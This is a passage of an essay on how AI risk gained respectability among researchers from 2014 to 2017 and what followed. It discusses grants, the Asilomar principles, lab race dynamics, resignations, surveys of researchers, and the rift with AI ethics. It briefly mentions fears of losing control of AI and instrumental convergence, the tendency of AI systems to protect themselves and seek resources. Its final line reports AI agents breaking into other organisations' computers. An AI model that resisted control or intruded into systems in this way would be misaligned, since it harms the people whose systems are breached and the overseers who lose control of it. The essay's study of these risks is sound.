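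Like nanotechnology, the Singularity Institute began with an ambitious goal, a popular following and not much technical research. FLI avoided the worst of nanotechnology's outcome by inviting researchers from neighbouring fields and letting them help write the letter. Still, Ngo is complaining about something like that outcome. The name "AI safety" attracted money, and the people who had started the subject received a fairly small part of it. They fared better than their counterparts in nanotechnology, since MIRI did get a sizeable grant and several of its ideas survived in "Concrete Problems".

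### Why one cause isn't enough

The accounts are easier to compare if one asks how well each explains the date of the change and the involvement of AI researchers.

| Account | What it puts first | Why 2014–15? | Why AI researchers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ngo | The search for prestige | Partly | Yes, since they had the prestige |
| Burden and colleagues | Better arguments | Partly, through Bostrom's book | Weakly |
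| Belfield | Activism by the AI community | No | It assumes their involvement |
| Campos and Schiff | A shared culture and donors | Partly, alongside progress in AI | Partly, through the laboratories |
| Ahmed and colleagues | Community-building | No, as most of the evidence is later | Weakly |
| Ochigame | Corporate interest | No, as it starts in 2016 | Yes, but for AI ethics |
| Gebru and Torres | Ideology | No, as it starts in the 1990s | Weakly |

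None of the explanations does well in both columns, and combining their strengths doesn't quite solve the problem, because the causes depended on one another. To use invented numbers, suppose FLI's letter had a 60% chance of winning over the field's leaders with both recent progress in deep learning and the Puerto Rico meeting behind it, a 10% chance with only one of them, and a 5% chance with neither. Removing either one lowers the chance by 50 percentage points, so someone who studies either could truthfully say that it made nearly all the difference. But the two together raised the chance by only 55 points, so they can't each get 50 points of the credit.

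People can make the opposite mistake about money. If Musk hadn't paid for FLI's first grants, Open Philanthropy might have provided more of the money, and without Open Philanthropy, Musk's gift would still have paid for most of the grants. Each donor looks unimportant because removing either one changes fairly little, but there would probably have been no grants if neither had given.

The causes also helped produce each other. Hassabis's warning worried Musk, who later paid for FLI's grants and co-founded OpenAI. The reception of Bostrom's book and the reports from Puerto Rico persuaded Karnofsky, whose grants then gave more researchers a reason to join. A critic who blames rich donors and an insider who credits the conference may be describing the same few days in January 2015, since donors helped pay for the conference and Musk promised his gift there.

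Nobody can separate the causes of AI risk's new respectability by comparing places, as Baker could for some of the causes of bioethics because the field developed differently in America and Europe. Researchers in Oxford, Cambridge and California read the same book, saw the same results from DeepMind, went to the same two conferences and often applied to the same donors. There was no second place where AI advanced just as fast without the book, the conferences and the donors.

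## Was the respectability genuine or superficial?

People can treat a subject with respect without believing in it. They can stop mocking it, sign a letter and accept a grant, then lose interest when the publicity fades. If AI risk gained more than this superficial respect between 2014 and 2017, we would expect at least some researchers to have believed the argument, acted on it and continued after the publicity faded.

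### Polite indifference in 2016

David Krueger remembers 2016 as when most colleagues stopped openly mocking AI risk. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had come out, and a leading machine-learning conference had held its first workshop on AI safety. When strangers at conferences asked about his work, he said he was trying to stop AI from taking over the world and killing everyone. They would say that was cool and describe their own research, on topics such as computer vision. If he asked whether they were worried, they said not really. He felt they were humouring him like a cult member until they could change the subject.

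In Krueger's summary, mainstream opinion ranged from "You're wasting your time" to "You're probably kind of wasting your time". Researchers tolerated the work because they tolerated a lot of speculative research. Krueger has some reason to remember his colleagues as complacent, since he founded a campaign group, Evitable. In *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (2026), he argues that people can stop AI if they target the chips it runs on.

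An attendee at the White House's Pittsburgh workshop that June who cared about long-term safety came away with a similar impression. Eric Horvitz amused the audience by calling superintelligence the "elephant in the room". He said scientists would have to engage with the worried experts, but he didn't say whether he thought they were right. Richard Mallah of FLI explained how even a slight mismatch between an AI system's values and people's could end very badly. The audience listened quietly, and nobody asked him about it in the panel afterwards. People laughed when someone asked whether countries racing to build AI should go "slow and secure" or "fast and risky".

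The speakers did care about safety, but often for a different reason. Andrew Moore of Carnegie Mellon feared that a single accident could frighten the public and freeze research that might save many lives. Fear for funding, which had once been a reason to keep quiet about AI's dangers, was now a reason to work on safety.

The attendee wrote that none of the sceptics seemed familiar with the arguments about controlling a superintelligence, and suspected that most had heard of the idea only through bad articles quoting Musk and Hawking. But the attendee later admitted that they hadn't asked any of the sceptics directly. Dario Amodei, who also spoke, knew the arguments. He called the long-term dangers "extreme versions of accident risk" and thought it was too early to work on them directly.

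These are the impressions of two people who had hoped to find allies and were disappointed. Their impressions still fit the anonymous survey of the same year, in which most researchers accepted the problem but ranked other work above it.

### What the early supporters did next

Nobody seems to have counted how many of the 37 teams that won FLI grants in 2015 kept working on AI risk. Among the teams that are easy to trace, some did and some did not.

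Katja Grace's AI Impacts was one of the smaller winners. According to its *FAQ*, Grace led further surveys of AI researchers in 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 survey drew 2,778 replies, more than any earlier survey of the field.

Tom Dietterich, another grant winner, was among the researchers Grace invited to take part in the survey in 2023. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that he declined after reading the questions because he thought many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He had already doubted the more dramatic warnings when he won FLI's money in 2015, and the grant evidently hadn't changed his mind.

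Paul Christiano, who had an FLI grant and co-wrote "Concrete Problems", is a much better example for the view that the respectability was genuine. He went to OpenAI and later founded the Alignment Research Center. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, began as a project there, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. By September 2026 Christiano was at Anthropic, the AI company Amodei had co-founded. He said he now saw "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", and leading AI pioneers backed his warning (Chivers (2026), *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

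The first safety teams at the laboratories also did real work on the problem. In 2017 Christiano, Amodei, DeepMind's Shane Legg and three colleagues published a way to teach a system a goal that is hard to write down. People watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and chose the one they preferred. A network learned to predict their choices, and the robot learned to behave in ways the network predicted people would prefer. This was a direct attempt to address the badly specified objectives that Bostrom and Russell had described.

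Companies later used the same method to turn language models into helpful chatbots such as ChatGPT. Research that began as safety work also made AI much easier to sell and helped start the commercial race that many safety researchers now fear. People can cite this research as evidence either that the early safety teams were a success or that they were a disaster.

### The Asilomar principles

The prominent supporters who ran companies are harder to judge. Musk, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all warned about AI and went on to lead companies that competed to build it. The fifth Asilomar principle, "Race Avoidance", is that teams developing AI "should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". The Last Invention names Altman and Amodei among the signatories.

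Max Tegmark read this principle on the podcast in November 2025 and said it was "very depressing" to see how some of the principles had aged. Another principle is that superintelligence should benefit all humanity rather than one state or organisation. Tegmark contrasted it with what he described as Amodei's open support for an American race to beat China. He thought the "starry-eyed" ideals of the time had gradually given way to competitive pressure.

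That doesn't prove the signatories were insincere in 2017. Suppose, with invented numbers, that four companies are racing and the chance of a catastrophe is 20%. If one slows down alone, the chance falls to 19%, but if all four slow down, it falls to 5%. A company whose leaders sincerely dread a catastrophe may keep racing, because by slowing down alone it would lose its place and remove only one percentage point of risk. If the leaders also think they are more careful than their rivals, they may believe that dropping out would make things worse. The principle was that companies should cooperate, but it included no way for them to check whether the others were cooperating.

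But an insincere company would say the same thing. Jacob Coxon, who worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic and resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, thought the two companies differed. According to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026), he said that many people at OpenAI hadn't taken the danger to heart, while people at Anthropic understood it well but believed that others would act irresponsibly, so they had to get there first. He called this an arrogant gamble. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he said, as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

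A better test of sincerity is whether companies would accept a limit that applied to everyone. In July 2026 nearly 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signatories included senior executives. Unlike FLI's 2015 letter, the statement says plainly that AI may advance "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". John Schulman, who also co-wrote "Concrete Problems", said he signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. A private conference had done something similar in 2015, but with a much vaguer document.

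That September, Amodei called for the industry to moderate its pace, and Altman and Musk publicly agreed. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* that President Trump rejected the idea, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". A company risks very little by asking for a rule that the government has refused to make, so the executives' words are still fairly weak evidence.

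Resignations are stronger evidence, because people who resign give something up. Josh Engels left DeepMind's safety team that month for METR and turned down offers from OpenAI and Anthropic. He put the chance of losing control of AI above 20%. Joe Benton, who had led Anthropic's "scalable oversight" team, also went to METR. He thought humanity might not survive what companies like Anthropic were building. Scalable oversight was one of the five problems in the 2016 paper, and ten years later Anthropic had a team with that name.

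### What changed after 2017

Respect for AI risk might have remained merely polite if AI had advanced slowly. In 2016 the easiest reason a researcher could give for ignoring it was that general AI was too remote to think about. Language models removed that reason. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, anyone with a web browser could use one program to write an essay, translate it and fix computer code. Language models also misbehaved in ways that researchers could study. Krueger thinks they finally showed the whole field that the problems safety researchers had been describing for more than a decade were practical.

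Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had played the danger down between 2014 and 2017, changed their public positions in 2023. That May, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and Ilya Sutskever all signed it. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes them as the three most cited AI researchers in history. The statement was only about extinction risk, whereas a person could have signed FLI's 2015 letter because of self-driving cars.

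Hinton probably changed his mind mostly about timing. In 2015 he already doubted that people could control superhuman AI, but he thought it was decades away. In an interview for his 2024 Nobel Prize, he listed loss of control among his worries, along with cyberattacks and engineered pandemics. Bengio moved further, from thinking that a few people should study the problem to leading, by January 2025, an international scientific report on AI safety that covered loss of control.

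Language models seem to have persuaded researchers whom a book, two conferences and several open letters had not, which supports the view that the earlier respectability was shallow. But in 2023 Hinton and Bengio could join an existing field, with technical papers and colleagues who had thought about the problem for years, whereas in 2013 they would have found MIRI and a few philosophers. It is impossible to know whether they would have spoken up without that field.

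The rest of the field changed less than its most famous members did. AI Impacts asked almost identical questions in each survey. The table combines the 2016 results with those from AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* and the 2023 results from Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers who replied | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
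| Date by which machines have even odds of doing every task better and more cheaply than people | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Median chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Share wanting more priority for safety research | About half | 69% | 70% |

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which spanned ChatGPT's release, the forecast date for human-level AI moved 13 years closer, but the median risk estimate stayed at 5%. The risk question concerned what would happen eventually, so someone could expect AI much sooner without thinking it any more likely to end badly. Support for safety research had already grown by the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT, and hardly changed afterward, even though a nearer date should make the problem seem more urgent. This is some of the best evidence that the respect AI risk had in 2016 lasted and deepened, although "safety research" still covered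 everything from faulty software to extinction.

A median can also obscure how many people are worried. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question's wording, put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more.

Critics suspect that worried researchers were more likely to reply. AI Impacts contacted about 20,000 people and heard from 15%, but the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress". Respondents who had thought little or very little about smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. That is a good answer to the critics, but it also raises the possibility that 5% is what people write when they have no firm opinion and don't want to rule anything out, rather than a considered belief.

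### The newest surveys

A team at University College London asked researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam sorted 3,718 answers by hand in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* Only 3.4% named existential risk, and another 4% named alignment or control. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and job losses.

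Karanam presents this as a correction to the headlines, but it doesn't contradict the figures from AI Impacts. A researcher can believe there is a 5% chance of extinction some day and still worry more about fake news this year. The London team's response rate was also only 4%, according to AI Impacts, which has a stake in the comparison. Karanam thinks the language of existential risk has spread well beyond the small group that invented it, since academics mentioned it about as often as people in industry did.

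Knowledge of the argument seems to have spread less than the language. In a smaller survey of AI experts, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", Bostrom's name for the tendency of AI systems to protect themselves and seek resources. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with such ideas. This could mean that learning the argument makes people worry, or that only worried people bother to learn it.

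Experts gave more alarming answers in other recent studies, but the questions covered broader dangers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in late 2025, 272 experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of risk more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nothing changed. But a loss of $100 billion counted as a catastrophe, as did a million deaths, a much higher bar. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. A cyberattack by criminals could meet either definition, so these answers are weak evidence of whether the experts expect to lose control of AI.

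The clearest sign of a change came in November 2026, when more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). This isn't a measure of belief in extinction either, since someone might want a slowdown to protect jobs or prevent cyberattacks. But it goes well beyond anything researchers supported in 2016, when only about half backed even the most modest requests for safety research.

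### The rift with AI ethics

The 2015 letter was worded broadly enough that people worried about biased software and people worried about extinction could both support it. The two groups soon began to compete for attention. Krueger traces the start of the split to about 2016, when some researchers complained that talk of superintelligence was a distraction. His example is "Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem", a New York Times article by the AI researcher Kate Crawford, published that June. At the Pittsburgh workshop that month, someone asked what it meant that mostly white people in America and Britain would be deciding the ethics of AI, and Andrew Moore had no direct answer.

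Krueger calls the complaint "zero-sum" thinking, but Crawford's side had some reason to see the two causes as rivals, since money was limited and newspapers could put only one AI story on the front page. The complaint is also a sign of how much standing AI risk had gained, because in 2010 nobody would have bothered to accuse the Singularity Institute of taking attention away from more serious work.

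In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured how far apart AI safety and AI ethics researchers had grown. They used keyword lists and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers about safety or ethics from more than 102,000 papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. About 83% of co-authorships were between researchers in the same camp, and 5% of the papers supplied more than 85% of the connections between the two camps. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors from the network, the share of co-authorships within one camp rose to almost 91%, so the link between the fields depends on relatively few people.

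The division may be less sharp than the headline figure suggests. Roytburg and Miller also found that 51% of authors with at least two papers had used keywords from both lists. Their data begin in 2020, so they can't show when the split started. The only evidence for that is testimony like Krueger's.

They describe two complaints behind it. People in AI ethics say that focusing on unlikely future disasters postpones justice for people AI is harming now. People in AI safety say that calls for justice or inclusion are often too vague for engineers to act on. Machine-learning researchers used to make almost the same complaint as this second one about Bostrom. Safety researchers had won respect by turning their worry into technical problems, and some apparently came to expect the same of everyone else.

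### Permission, resources and agreement

The new acceptance was genuine but narrower than it looked in 2017. Researchers could now publish on AI safety and win grants for it, and this remained true, but many academics still didn't respect those who did. Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics had dismissed the subject as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an AI researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". The taboo that a speaker at Asilomar wanted to break in 2017 weakened afterwards but took years to disappear.

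In 2014 a researcher might have kept quiet about the dangers of AI to avoid looking foolish, but by the 2020s an employer might prefer silence because its products were valuable. Jacob Hilton, who did research at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, felt "relatively well-insulated" from its business. From about 2022, though, OpenAI and DeepMind tightened their control over what staff could publish. A former OpenAI employee describes an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who checked papers for anything unflattering, and says that researchers began to avoid projects they might not be allowed to publish.

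The resources had the most lasting effect. Funding from 2015 to 2017 was small, but it supported people who were ready when language models made the subject urgent and who could then teach others. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs beginners with experienced safety researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has spent more than $205 million on the effects of advanced AI since January 2024. Saphra says the subject is now so popular that "academia is not hurting for students".

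This money has also kept the field dependent on a small group of people. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, warns that funders and researchers who live and work in the same few buildings can mistake groupthink for truth. Many of those trained also went to work for the companies whose products they feared. People who take AI risk seriously disagree about whether that made the products safer or just better. It is one of their main disagreements, and nobody has a good way to measure the effect.

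The events of 2014 to 2017 deserve the least credit for researchers' agreement with the argument for AI risk. Some researchers came to believe it in those years, and a few have since given up good jobs because of it. But the median estimate of the danger was 5% in both 2016 and 2023. By the time most researchers in a survey wanted to slow AI down, they had seen AI agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta break into other organisations' computers.
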